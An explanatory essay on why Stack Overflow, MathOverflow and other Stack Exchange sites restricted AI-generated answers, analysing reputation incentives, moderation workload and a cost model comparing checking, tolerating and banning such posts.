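# Bans on AI answers at expert question-and-answer sites, and what they show about the cost of checking

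## How expert question-and-answer sites check what is posted

On expert question-and-answer sites, people post questions about a technical subject and volunteers who know the subject answer in public. The answers stay online, so someone with the same problem years later can find them through a search engine. The best known site is Stack Overflow, for computer programming. MathOverflow, for research mathematics, is much smaller. Since December 2022, both sites and a number of others have restricted answers that people get from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026, copy dated 29 July) bans all use of generative AI in posts, on the grounds that these systems are too rarely correct.

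Wrong answers were common on these sites long before 2022, and the sites had ways of dealing with them. Whether the sites needed a special rule for AI depends on how those checks work and whose time they take.

### The company and the volunteers

Stack Overflow opened in 2008 and is the flagship of the Stack Exchange network. Stack Exchange, Inc., which the investment group Prosus has owned since 2021, operates all the network's sites. The network has 173 sites and more than 100 million visitors a month, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 2023 strike by many of its moderators over the company's AI policy. New questions on Stack Overflow fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 969 in September 2026, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026).

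The company supplies the servers, the software and a paid staff. Unpaid contributors write the questions and answers, which anyone may reuse with credit, and do most of the moderation. Each site sets many of its own rules, within a code of conduct that covers the whole network, and its users argue about those rules on a companion "meta" site.

MathOverflow is more independent. Stack Exchange runs the site, but a separate nonprofit owns its name and domain, according to the MathOverflow meta page *Who owns MathOverflow?* (copy dated 23 October 2025). If the nonprofit decides to leave the network, the company must hand over a complete database within thirty days and stop using its own copy. The contract does not settle who has the final say on moderation, but one comment on the page describes an informal understanding, in which the mathematicians told the company that inappropriate moderation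 by its employees would make them want to leave.

### One answer's path through the system

Suppose a programmer asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the remaining items in their original order. Another user replies with one line of code, `list(set(items))`, and a sentence of explanation. The reply is wrong because a Python set discards duplicates but does not preserve order.

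An answer appears under the question as soon as its author posts it. Other users can then vote it up or down, and the site shows the net score beside it. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on Stack Overflow, explains that these votes rank posts in the site's search and display and add up to each author's reputation score.

The asker can also mark one answer as accepted. Acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker, according to the site's explanation, reproduced in *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019). Many askers never come back to accept anything, and those who do may not switch when a better answer arrives. In the Python case, an asker who tries the code on the list 1, 2, 2, 3 will probably get 1, 2, 3 and accept the answer. The list 3, 1, 3, 2 would have exposed the fault, because the code tends to return 1, 2, 3 where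 the asker wanted 3, 1, 2.

A reader who spots the mistake can downvote the answer, comment that the order is lost, or flag the post for the moderators. An experienced user can edit the code. Users with some standing also work through review queues, which are lists of posts awaiting a second look. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) tied each of these powers to a level of reputation: 15 points to flag, 500 to review posts by new users, and 2,000 to edit anything. At 20,000 points a user could vote to delete an answer, but only if its score was negative, so ordinary users could not delete a wrong answer with a few upvotes, whatever their reputation. The thresholds may have changed since. Stack Overflow (2026) lists wider access to voting and comments among its recent changes.

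Moderators are the last check. They are volunteers, usually elected, who can delete posts and suspend users. A moderator's single vote takes effect at once, while other users need several votes. One moderator told Karlsson, in *Extracting expert knowledge, schools of moderation, and StackExchange*, that moderators can also look at private contact details to catch people who run several accounts. Stack Overflow's *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018) counted more than 600 moderators across the network, many giving over ten hours a week.

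Stack Overflow's founding idea was that moderators should have little to do. It described them as "human exception handlers" and wanted to spread the work of moderation over thousands of tiny efforts by regular users. The duties it listed for moderators are mostly cleanup, covering spam, off-topic questions, the worst-rated posts and disputes. The list doesn't include checking whether code runs or a proof holds, which is left to whoever happens to read the answer and vote.

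### Why reputation favours many quick answers

Contributors to the network earn reputation points instead of money. Stack Exchange's *How does reputation work*, in a copy dated 1 December 2025, lists a gain of 10 points for an upvote and 15 for an accepted answer, and a loss of 2 for a downvote. A new account starts at one point and cannot fall below it, so a newcomer whose first ten answers receive only downvotes loses no points. A newcomer can still gain a lot from one upvote. The median user in the sample for *Good Question!* had 15 points, and a single upvote raised that total by 67%.

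One upvote therefore cancels five downvotes, which rewards posting in volume. For example, a careful contributor who spends an hour on one answer with an 80% chance of an upvote can expect 8 points. A careless contributor posts twenty answers in the same hour, each with a 20% chance of one upvote and a 40% chance of one downvote. Each answer is worth an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 points, for a total of 24. The probabilities are invented, but the network does award 10 points for an upvote and deduct 2 for a downvote.

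Answering quickly, ideally first, is also among the best ways to collect reputation, according to earlier work cited in *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018). *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) says that questions may start to receive answers within about 21 minutes, and warns that contributors may pick easy or popular topics for the points. In its own data, however, accepted answers tended to come after a delay, which surprised the researchers, so being first does not guarantee acceptance.

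The network limits the points an author can gain from upvotes and suggested edits to 200 a day, and deleting a post usually takes back the points it brought. But the limit is generous, since it allows twenty upvotes a day, and deletion helps only after somebody notices the problem. Users of other sites have faced the same temptation. GitHub, which hosts software projects, tells users of its forum not to post AI text verbatim to inflate their reputation. A participant quotes this rule in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a thread on the Python language's forum.

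### What an upvote says about correctness

An upvote takes one click, and it counts the same whether the voter ran the code, knows the subject well, or just found the explanation clear.

The strength of an upvote as evidence is the chance that a correct answer would get it, divided by the chance that a wrong answer would. If a voter tests answers and upvotes 90% of correct ones and 10% of wrong ones, an upvote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by nine. If a voter goes by appearance and upvotes 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, because most wrong answers look fine, an upvote multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Five such upvotes, if they were independent, would multiply the odds by about 2.5, still far less than one upvote from the tester. When wrong answers look exactly as good as correct ones, the factor is 1, and no number of votes based on appearance helps.

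The votes are not independent either. Early upvotes lift an answer in the ranking, which brings it more readers, who see the score before they judge the content. An author's standing probably has a similar effect. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* found that the answerer's reputation was one of the strongest predictors of acceptance. This may be because people with high reputation are right more often, or because askers defer to them. The voting rules also favor upvotes. Voters lose a reputation point when they downvote an answer but lose nothing when they upvote, so a reader who only suspects an error has a small reason not to downvote. The early rules also let users upvote at 15 points but downvote only at 100, according to Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010).

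In extreme cases, votes can have nothing to do with correctness. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts from the network's meta sites and found six kinds of reputation fraud. The most common was the voting ring, a group whose members upvote one another. In one case a moderator deleted an account for its part in a ring that was "propping up low-quality or incorrect content". The researchers also wrote two programs to detect suspicious accounts, and Stack Overflow had already removed reputation from around 60–80% of the users the programs flagged. These findings cover only cheating, so they don't show how often honest voters approve a wrong answer.

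Experienced contributors can fairly reply that voting has mostly worked. A former moderator told Wu and colleagues that the top one or two answers are always the ones that solve the problem, and when the company proposed to remove the reputation threshold for voting, contributors defended it as a form of quality control. For common programming problems this is quite believable, because many of the people who vote on an answer had the same problem and have just tried the solution. Votes are less reliable for new answers, obscure questions and subjects where answers are hard to try, but readers can't tell this from the score.

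### Generation, verification and identification costs

It helps to separate three costs that these sites impose on different people.

Generation cost is the time and money needed to produce an answer that looks plausible. The poster pays it. Verification cost is the expert time needed to establish whether an answer is correct, and it falls on readers. Identification cost is the effort needed to establish whether AI wrote a text, whatever its correctness. It matters only where a site bans AI text, and there it lands mainly on moderators. The cost gap is the difference between verification cost and generation cost for the same answer:

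cost gap = verification cost − generation cost

Anyone can type the one-line Python answer in a minute, and a programmer who knows how sets behave will reject it in seconds. A reader without that knowledge could run the code, see the right output and wrongly conclude that it works, so checking also depends on knowing which test to run. Other programming answers can take hours to check, because the checker needs a particular version of a library or a database, or has to reproduce a fault that appears only under heavy traffic.

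Suppose an answer on a research mathematics site gives a plausible one-page proof that the product of a normal space with the unit interval is always normal. (A topological space is normal if any two closed sets with no point in common sit inside open sets with no point in common.) The claim is false. Mary Ellen Rudin constructed the first counterexample without extra axioms in 1971, twenty years after Clifford Dowker raised the question. A topologist who remembers her example can dismiss the proof without reading it. If nobody has settled the question, the reader has to check the proof one inference at a time, and the bad step may well be one that holds in every space the reader is used to. A program can check the proof only if the author has also written it in a formal language.

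The effort needed to identify who wrote an answer follows a different pattern from the effort needed to check it. The Python line is easy to check, but a person and a language model would type it the same way, so no amount of effort will reveal which of them wrote it. A page of mathematical prose offers more clues of style, and twenty such pages from one account in an hour offer many more, but every page could still be correct.

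### Writing effort as a screen

Before late 2022, the effort of writing an answer kept some bad answers from being posted. To write a plausible one, a person had to know the vocabulary, put together code or an argument that looked right, and spend perhaps half an hour on it. Most people who knew nothing about the subject could not do this, and most who did not care whether they were right would not bother, at least not twenty times a day. Voters who judged an answer by its appearance were relying on this rough test of knowledge and effort, probably without thinking about it.

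Screening missed some bad answers. Confident experts posted honest mistakes, and copying always took little effort. One complaint collected by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describes students who opened dozens of accounts and answered their own questions with mostly plagiarised text. But a copier needs an existing answer that fits the question, and a reader can often find the original by searching.

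A language model removes both limits. It writes new text for any question in the tone of someone who knows the subject, and using it is as easy for a person who cannot understand the result as for an expert. Long-standing contributors told Wu and colleagues that after ChatGPT's release, many newcomers posted AI answers with minimal checking to gain reputation quickly. These contributors were unhappy about the change and were relying on memory, so their accounts are better evidence of what newcomers did than of how many did it. The moderators' statement from December 2022, quoted in The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*, put the number of answers in the thousands. Someone with knowledge of the subject had to read each one in detail, and there were too many for the volunteers to handle.

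In a hypothetical case, a person needs 30 minutes to write a programming answer and an expert needs 20 minutes to check it, so experts can keep up with an equal number of writers. If a model cuts the writing time to one minute, checking still takes 20. One person can then post 20 answers in 20 minutes, and checking them takes six hours and 40 minutes of expert time.

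## What the written policies say, and the reasons they give

OpenAI released ChatGPT on Wednesday, 30 November 2022, and by the following Monday Stack Overflow had a written rule against posting its answers. The moderators on the site that weekend wrote the rule after consulting the company that runs it. According to the history that Stack Overflow now prints under the rule, they felt a duty to keep the site working while everyone else argued about the rule, but they called it temporary because they did not think they had the right to bind the whole site permanently.

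### How the temporary ban became permanent

The first version of Stack Overflow's policy, which Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quoted at length, covered answers written with ChatGPT. The version in force in 2026 gives nearly the same reasons, but it covers every generative AI tool and everything users post except the text on their own profiles. It also forbids users to have an AI reword answers they wrote.

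Users voted heavily in favor of the rule, and the company let each site set its own policy on AI text, so the rule was no longer called "temporary." The one serious interruption came in 2023, when the company told moderators to stop removing posts just because they looked AI-written, and many moderators went on strike. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* records the instruction.

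By January 2024, Stack Exchange was announcing the ban in a banner that appears when someone clicks into the answer box. The company reported that in a trial, the banner made no significant difference to answer rates, but users flagged fewer posts as AI-written. Fewer people may have posted AI text, or those who did may have tried harder to hide it.

### The argument for the ban

The moderators began by arguing that AI tools are too rarely correct. They gave no figure and did not say how accurate a model would have to be before they lifted the ban. A high error rate would not justify a ban by itself, because beginners also post many wrong answers, and the site lets them post and relies on voters to sort good answers from bad.

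Voters cannot sort AI answers so easily, because a wrong one usually looks as if it might be good. Such answers are also very easy to produce, even for people who cannot or will not check them. The moderators concluded that thousands of these posts, many needing a close expert reading, had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who look after quality.

The argument depends on all of these steps. If wrong AI answers looked wrong, voters would vote them down in seconds. If each one took half an hour to write, there would be few of them. If a program could test them all at once, the number would not matter.

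The claim about accuracy is the one most likely to go out of date, and the 2026 text repeats it without new evidence. But the work of finding errors does not fall in proportion to the error rate. Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes to check an answer. If half the answers are wrong, the expert spends an average of 40 minutes for each error found. If only one in 20 is wrong, that rises to six hours and 40 minutes. With fewer errors to do harm, though, a site might reasonably stop looking for them.

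### Why the ban covers correct answers

Stack Overflow's moderators can penalise a user for posting AI text "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable", a phrase that was already in the December 2022 version. A programmer who gets a fix from a chatbot, runs it and posts the working code still breaks the rule.

Stack Overflow's ban is an origin rule, meaning that moderators remove a post because AI wrote it, even if it is correct. Under a quality rule, which considers only a post's content, they would have to show that an answer was wrong before deleting it, and they had no time for the expert reading that takes. Under the origin rule, they have to work out who wrote the text instead, but the standard of proof is low, since they need only believe that a user has used AI. The site also loses some good answers under this rule.

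The moderators also wrote that they had to act quickly, which meant dealing with users rather than individual posts. A moderator on the network's physics site looked up 16 users whom the team had warned over AI text in the first five months of 2023, and posted the results under Physics Stack Exchange's *Physics.SE remains a site by humans, for humans*. Ten had posted all their answers on a single day, about five each, and only three had any surviving posts from after their suspension. The sample is tiny, but if most people who post AI answers do it in one burst, a single decision about a user deals with the whole burst and prevents the next one.

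An account also gives moderators more evidence than a single post does. In *ChatGPT answers not permitted*, a moderator of Server Fault, the network's site for people who run computer servers, set out an early ban and admitted to having little time for investigations. The moderator planned to rely on two signs, a positive score from an AI-detection program and a run of fairly long posts on unrelated subjects within a short time. The second sign is visible only across several posts.

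### What MathOverflow forbids and tolerates

Each site on the network also has a help page that explains its AI rules to ordinary users. According to an October 2025 copy of MathOverflow's page, *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?*, moderators will probably delete a post and take back any reputation it earned if they judge that AI produced its mathematical part. Repeat offenders risk a warning or a suspension.

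MathOverflow tolerates AI editing and translation on the grounds that these transform a text rather than generate it, and it asks authors to disclose them. A mathematician who proves a lemma herself can have a model correct her English and post the result with a note saying so. But she would break the rule by posting a proof the model wrote, even if she had checked every line, because the core mathematics must come from human sources.

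On Stack Overflow she would break the rule both times. The moderators there don't explain why they ban rewording, but a likely reason is that a moderator who can't see the author's draft can't tell a reworded answer from a generated one, so an exemption would give everyone an excuse. A similar but smaller concern applies on MathOverflow, where even disclosed polishing can count as disruption if someone posts a lot of it in a short time.

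### Which reasons depend on the accuracy of the models

MathOverflow's October 2025 page rests partly on the claim that AI cannot consistently answer the site's questions, which are hard even for leading experts. The site may have revised this wording since, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that claim out of date. Duminil-Copin, a professor at Geneva and at IHES, a research institute near Paris, wrote in *Care for a little more AI?* (August 2026) that frontier models were without question far better than he was at many mathematical tasks. He mentioned their encyclopedic knowledge of his field, where he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. He also asked whether mathematicians should welcome a rapid spread of AI proofs, so his doubts did not depend on the models being bad at mathematics.

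In a November 2025 copy of its version of the help page *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?*, Stack Overflow says that AI tools cannot cite their sources to the network's standard, and that some of the sources they list are irrelevant or don't exist. This reason, too, may weaken as the tools improve, since a tool that searches first and links to what it found could overcome much of the problem.

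Both help pages also say that askers expect an answer that a person has written and vetted. They argue that human vetting ensures a factual and complete answer, but this holds only as long as people catch errors that models make. MathOverflow adds that people bring questions there because they want feedback from an actual expert, a reason that does not depend on error rates. An expert can take follow-up questions, say which parts of an argument are routine, and admit to being unsure.

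This reflects a wider norm among mathematicians. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies that drew on more than 600 survey replies, describes the norm as a duty of authors to understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It also points out that AI can now produce arguments that the person who prompted it can neither understand nor check. MathOverflow's request that users post only mathematics they could provide themselves guards against posts of that kind.

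But the norm does not fully justify MathOverflow's rule, which excludes even the mathematician who checked every line of the AI's lemma, understands it and can answer for it. The site needs a further argument for excluding her, perhaps that readers cannot tell her from someone who only claims to have checked. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, also starts from the view that generating a proof does not verify it, but proposes a separate site where mathematicians can openly examine, correct and eventually validate results produced by AI.

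The remaining argument on both help pages is that askers can consult the same AI themselves, so a pasted answer gives them nothing they could not already get. This argument gets stronger as models improve and more people use them, but it has two weaknesses. First, a site's answers also serve later readers, who are saved trouble when someone has already found and checked a good answer. Second, the strongest models are not open to everyone. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* complains that some companies test advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use. If someone with access to such a model posted its answer, the asker could not have obtained it alone.

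Moderators of English Language & Usage Stack Exchange (2022) objected that when people upvote an AI answer, its poster gets credit for something they may know nothing about. Enough credit also brings editing and reviewing powers, which such a person may not be able to use well. This objection would hold even if every AI answer were right.

### What other sites on the network chose

The company offers its sites two standard texts, one that forbids AI answers and one that requires authors to cite the tool. In January 2024 it planned to make both optional. A user then pointed out that the network's code of conduct already prohibited AI text without attribution, so the company made the citation requirement the default and added it to every site's help pages that February. A site that wants the ban instead must discuss it on its meta site, reach a consensus and then apply to the company's community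 team. Software Engineering Stack Exchange, the site for questions about software design, chose the ban. Its policy page, in a copy from December 2025, has the same title as Stack Overflow's and almost the same wording.

Server Fault's page of the same title, in a copy from November 2025, gives the default policy in full. Authors must name the tool and mark which parts of the post came from it. They should quote only what supports their own points, not paste the whole output. The stated purpose is to let readers judge the post with its limitations in mind, or skip it.

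This default lies between an origin rule and a quality rule. A correct AI answer can stay if its author discloses its origin, but moderators may remove it otherwise. They therefore still have to identify undisclosed AI answers, which are the hard ones to spot. Labeling also leaves readers to check the answers, and an honest author may lose votes to someone who posts similar text without a label.

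A newcomer who reads Server Fault's help page will think that cited AI answers are welcome, but an early post by one of the site's moderators promised to delete AI answers and suspend the accounts behind them. The moderator had offered that post as a starting point for discussion, so the policy may have changed since, or nobody may have applied to replace the help page's default text.

Physics Stack Exchange's policy was at first closer to a quality rule. In *Please don't use computer-generated text for questions or answers on Physics* (2022), its moderators described Stack Overflow's ban as mostly a response to volume. The site had found only a few AI posts, and the moderators thought their existing standards on originality, attribution and respect for other people's time would cover them.

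Two of their examples show how much the effort of checking can vary. One chatbot answer paired a temperature of 3,631 kelvin with a wavelength of 3,631 nanometres. By Wien's law, a hot body glows most strongly at a wavelength, in nanometres, of about 2.9 million divided by its temperature in kelvin. Anyone who remembers this can see in seconds that the wavelength should be near 800 nanometres.

In the other case, a commenter asked for references and the author added three papers on superconductivity. A moderator looked for them and found that two of the named physicists had published together in two of the cited journal volumes. But the third physicist seemed to have joined them only later, and none of their joint titles contained the phrase that appeared in some form in all the cited titles. The moderator doubted that this kind of checking was a good use of anyone's time.

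Even then, Physics treated undisclosed AI text as plagiarism, however good it was, and usually suspended the author, its moderators explained in June 2023. They were much more cautious about posts that were merely bad. They could look into each case because there were so few, with 17 warnings in about six months. One of them estimated that Stack Overflow had 4.5 times as many moderators as Physics and 50 times as many questions, or about 11 times as many questions per moderator.

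By 2025 Physics had a full ban, worded the same as Stack Overflow's. A moderator who posts as rob asked users to report suspected AI posts mainly as "very low quality", because that sends them to a queue where experienced users can review them. Otherwise a handful of moderators would have to decide alone, and rob did not want them to end up suspending people for using em-dashes. The written rule is about where a post came from, but much of its enforcement goes through a queue meant for bad content, and a polished, correct AI answer could easily survive review there.

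### The company's own AI Assist

On 2 December 2025, with the ban still in force, the company made its own AI answering tool, AI Assist, generally available on Stack Overflow. The tool searches the network for human-written answers relevant to a user's typed question. An AI model then fills any gaps in the summary of those answers from its own knowledge. If the search finds nothing, the model answers alone, as Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025) explains.

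Many contributors thought this was hypocritical. Stack Overflow's (2025) announcement on the network's meta site had a score of −363 in one copy, and a commenter asked whether the ban applied only to everyone else's AI. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (2026), a study of how contributors reacted to the company's AI projects, found disputes over attribution, compensation and trust.

The objection has some force, given the reasons on Stack Overflow's help page. No person checks the answers that the model gives on its own. When one user asked how to turn AI Assist off, it responded with the text of the ban on generative AI. The company also advertises clear attribution, but another user asked how to attach a function to a single instance of a Python class and got code identical to an accepted answer from 14 years earlier, with no link to it. A staff member replied that the search had found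 nothing relevant.

The best reply is that the ban governs what people post. AI Assist shows its answer to the person who asked for it. The answer does not appear under a question on the site, earn reputation or enter a review queue, so no volunteer has to check it. The asker must check it or risk relying on a wrong answer. This fully answers the moderators' argument of December 2022, which was about the flood of posts volunteers had to read. It would not excuse the company's earlier trial of AI-drafted answers on the network itself. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reported a largely negative response to that trial.

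The reply is also a weaker defense of the help page. The page's claim that AI tools cannot cite sources properly either applies to AI Assist too or needs rewriting. Volunteers wrote the ban and the company built the product, which helps explain the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

AI Assist strengthens the case for the ban in one way. Its answers end with an invitation to ask the community if the reply didn't help. Anyone who accepts has already read an AI answer that didn't help, and a volunteer who pastes in another is giving them the same kind of answer.

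## A model of when banning is cheaper than checking

A site that receives an AI answer can leave it up, ask an expert to check it, or delete it because AI wrote it. Stack Overflow's moderators chose to delete AI answers because, they said, wrong ones look plausible, arrive in large numbers and take experts a long time to read. A simple model shows how these reasons combine to justify a ban, and when they would stop doing so. The model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

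### The three options

Let p be the probability that an AI answer is correct. A correct answer benefits the site's readers by B, and a wrong answer that stays up harms them by H. Checking whether an answer is correct takes V, and identifying it as AI-written takes D. B, H, V and D are all in minutes of expert time, so B = 10 means that readers gain as much from the answer as from ten minutes of an expert's work.

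For now, assume that checks never miss an error and that moderators always recognize AI text. The expected value of each option is then:

- Leave the answer up: pB − (1 − p)H
- Check it, and delete it if it is wrong: pB − V
- Remove it because AI wrote it: −D

Removal is the best option when D + pB is less than both V and (1 − p)H. The first condition makes removal better than checking, because −D > pB − V rearranges to D + pB < V. The second makes it better than leaving the answer up.

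The same rule follows from comparing each option with an ideal in which the site keeps every correct answer and drops every wrong one with no effort. That ideal is worth pB per answer. Leaving answers up falls short of it by the harm the wrong ones do, (1 − p)H. Checking falls short by V, and removal falls short by D plus pB, the value of the correct answers lost. The site should pick the option with the smallest shortfall. Generation cost determines how many answers arrive, but it doesn't appear in the rule because it doesn't affect how the site should treat any one of them.

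Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar test to the whole economy. They count a task as verifiable only if checking it costs less than the most anyone would pay to have it checked. In the model here, that limit is the smaller of D + pB and (1 − p)H. They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because firms will be tempted to use it unchecked. Unlike many firms, a question-and-answer site can refuse the work.

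### Four cases

The table uses B = 10 and D = 2 throughout.

| p | H | V | Leave up | Check | Remove | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 15 | −15 | −10 | −2 | Remove |
| 0.9 | 40 | 15 | 5 | −6 | −2 | Leave up |
| 0.9 | 200 | 15 | −11 | −6 | −2 | Remove |
| 0.9 | 200 | 5 | −11 | 4 | −2 | Check |

At p = 0.5, leaving an answer up does 20 minutes of harm on average and brings 5 minutes of benefit. Checking it prevents the harm but takes 15 minutes, while a correct answer is worth only 10 and half the answers are wrong. Removing every answer is therefore better than either, even though it discards the correct ones.

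When p rises to 0.9, the expected harm drops to 4 minutes. That is less than the time a check takes, so the site does best to tolerate the errors. But if a wrong answer does 200 minutes of harm, as bad advice about storing passwords might, removal is again the best option at the same accuracy. It remains the best option until checks become quick enough, and at V = 5 the site does best to check everything.

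In both cases where removal is the best option, all three options have negative values, so the site would be better off if nobody had posted the answer. That is a reason to delete AI answers and also suspend people who keep posting them.

If checking is impractical, removing answers is better than leaving them up when p is below (H − D)/(H + B). This threshold is 0.76 for the harmless question (H = 40) and about 0.94 for the password question (H = 200). A site-wide ban removes answers to both, so at p = 0.9 it would be right for the password question and wrong for the harmless one.

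### Which answers are cheap to check

In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the time it takes to check a solution with the time it takes to find one. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Proposing a new diet takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

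A question-and-answer site has to compare the time it takes to check an answer with the time it takes to produce a plausible one, rather than the time it takes to solve the problem, because people can post plausible answers without solving anything. Someone can fill a sudoku grid with random digits in a minute, and a reader will spot a repeated digit even faster. A language model can also produce a false proof in about a minute, but a referee may need days to find the bad step. A puzzle site could therefore handle many more wrong answers than a mathematics site could.

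Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can grade a competition problem with an answer key, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check code in seconds without reading it. In such cases, checking an answer takes less work than writing it.

The tests have to be good, though. The benchmark SWE-bench asks AI systems to fix real bugs in open-source software and grades the fixes with the projects' own tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) explains that passing these tests is necessary for a fix to be correct but doesn't guarantee it. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests for tasks whose original ones were too weak. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 fixes that had passed in one version of the benchmark turned out to be wrong, as did 170 of 599 in another version. These rates apply only to tasks with weak tests.

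The research organization METR asked four maintainers, who look after open-source projects, to review 296 AI fixes. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. METR adjusted the estimate for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had accepted. Some of their objections were to style, which matters less in a forum answer. The AI systems also dated from 2024 and 2025.

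Even an imperfect test can be better than a ban. Suppose a test takes one minute and catches 70% of wrong answers, with p = 0.9 and H = 200. The errors it misses do an average of 6 minutes of harm per answer, so the site gains 9 − 1 − 6 = 2 minutes per answer. That is better than removing the answer, which yields −2, or using a perfect check that takes 15 minutes.

Without tests, a reader has to work through the code. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) claims that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. That claim is probably too strong for routine scripts but believable for code that does something unfamiliar.

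Long arguments in prose take a lot of work to check for the same reason. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that a paper turns a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into linear text, and every reader has to rebuild the network. Ma proposes that authors publish the network too, so that different people can check small pieces of it. Mathematicians already do something like this when they split a theorem into short claims before writing a machine-checkable proof. Splitting an argument takes expert judgment and gives the author more work, but it saves every later reader time.

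Reports of security flaws are hard to check for a different reason. In *The pressure* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a widely used program for transferring data, lists what his team does for each report. They verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared and draft a public warning. Some of this is repair rather than checking, but the team can't judge a flaw's severity without understanding how an attacker might use it.

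Catalini and colleagues give two more reasons why checking can be expensive. First, whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the truth comes out. A compiler reports an error at once, but a security flaw can stay hidden for years. Second, experts who check faster also charge more. One who works twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour raises the cost of a check by half.

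### More answers than the experts can check

If 1,000 AI answers arrive in a week and each takes 15 minutes to check, experts need 250 hours, which is more than six people working full time. If moderators only have to identify the answers as AI-written, at two minutes each, they need about 33 hours and don't have to know the subject. If they judge whole accounts instead, with five answers per account and two minutes for each account, they need less than seven hours.

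According to Ma, a community can keep filtering only while the effort of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within its total capacity. Beyond that point, a ban can make sense even if checking is the best way to treat any single answer. Suppose the experts in the table's fourth case have 50 hours a week. At five minutes per answer, they can check 600 of the 1,000 answers. Leaving the other 400 up unchecked has an average value of −11, while having moderators remove them has a value of −2, so the site should check what it can and remove the rest.

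*NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery with AI, considers a system that generates and checks items out of one budget. The number of items it can handle is the budget divided by the amount each item uses. With a budget of 250 hours, a system that takes 30 minutes to generate an answer and 15 to check it can handle 333 answers. Cutting generation to one minute raises that to 937, and cutting it to zero raises it only to 1,000. Stack Overflow's volunteers are worse off, because they get none of the time that posters save.

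More accurate AI reduces checking time, but only up to a point. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a worker who keeps prompting an AI and checking its output until something passes. The expected checking time is the time per check divided by the AI's success rate, p. If each check takes 15 minutes, finding one correct answer takes an average of 30 minutes of checking at p = 0.5 and just under 17 at p = 0.9. The average can't fall below 15 minutes as long as experts check every answer, so 1,000 perfect answers would still take 250 hours to check.

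The curl project had this problem in 2026. Its team of seven had been getting three or four security reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). By May 2026, Stenberg was seeing more than one a day, and their quality was "way higher than ever before". Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever and worried about his colleagues' health.

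A ban on AI reports would make little sense for curl. The program has perhaps 30 billion installations, so a correct report is very valuable, and removing it unread would lose that value. In the model's terms, B is so large that the team has to check reports, even though it doesn't have enough hours to check them all.

### When the asker can use the same AI

If askers can consult the same AI themselves, as the sites' help pages point out, B should count only what the post adds to what the AI would tell them, not the full value of a correct answer, as it has so far. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025) models users as having this choice and picking an AI or a forum according to how useful each is. In a proposed *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* for the discussion forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern wants people to improve AI text before posting it as their own reply, for example by checking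 that its references exist.

Suppose a correct pasted answer adds 1 instead of 10. In the second case in the table, where p = 0.9 and H = 40, leaving the answer up is now worth 0.9 − 4 = −3.1, so removing it is better, at −2. The accuracy above which leaving answers up is better than a ban rises from 0.76 to about 0.93. In the fourth case, where checking was best, a five-minute check is now worth −4.1, so removal is better there too. A ban can therefore still make sense after AI becomes accurate, because people who have good AI tools of their own gain less from a copy of the output.

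This argument treats B and H differently. If the asker would have gotten the same wrong answer from a chatbot, the post adds little harm as well as little benefit. If H, like B, falls to a tenth of its value, it becomes 4. Removal is then no longer worthwhile once p is above 0.4, and the ban should end much earlier than before.

How far H falls depends on how readers treat the post. Someone who uses a chatbot knows that no expert has looked at the answer, but someone who finds the same text on Stack Overflow two years later, with three upvotes, may assume that people have tested it. A wrong post does these readers harm that the chatbot alone would not have done. A visible label can partly substitute for a ban because it warns readers to be careful, which lowers H.

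The model also doesn't support keeping a ban forever. With H = 40, once p passes 0.95, the expected harm from a post is less than the two minutes of identification work, even if the post adds no value. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) reaches a similar result for platforms such as YouTube. In its model, as AI improves, the best policy goes from strict deterrence to partial screening and finally to deregulation. The result applies only loosely to expert question-and-answer sites, because the platforms in that model earn money from viewers' attention and don't pay anyone to check whether a video is correct.

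The relevant p is also the accuracy of the tools posters use. Ma argues that better AI won't solve the problem by itself, because careless authors can keep using worse systems. By late 2026 the best models were far more accurate than the ChatGPT of 2022, but someone who wants to post fifty answers in an evening may well use whatever is free.

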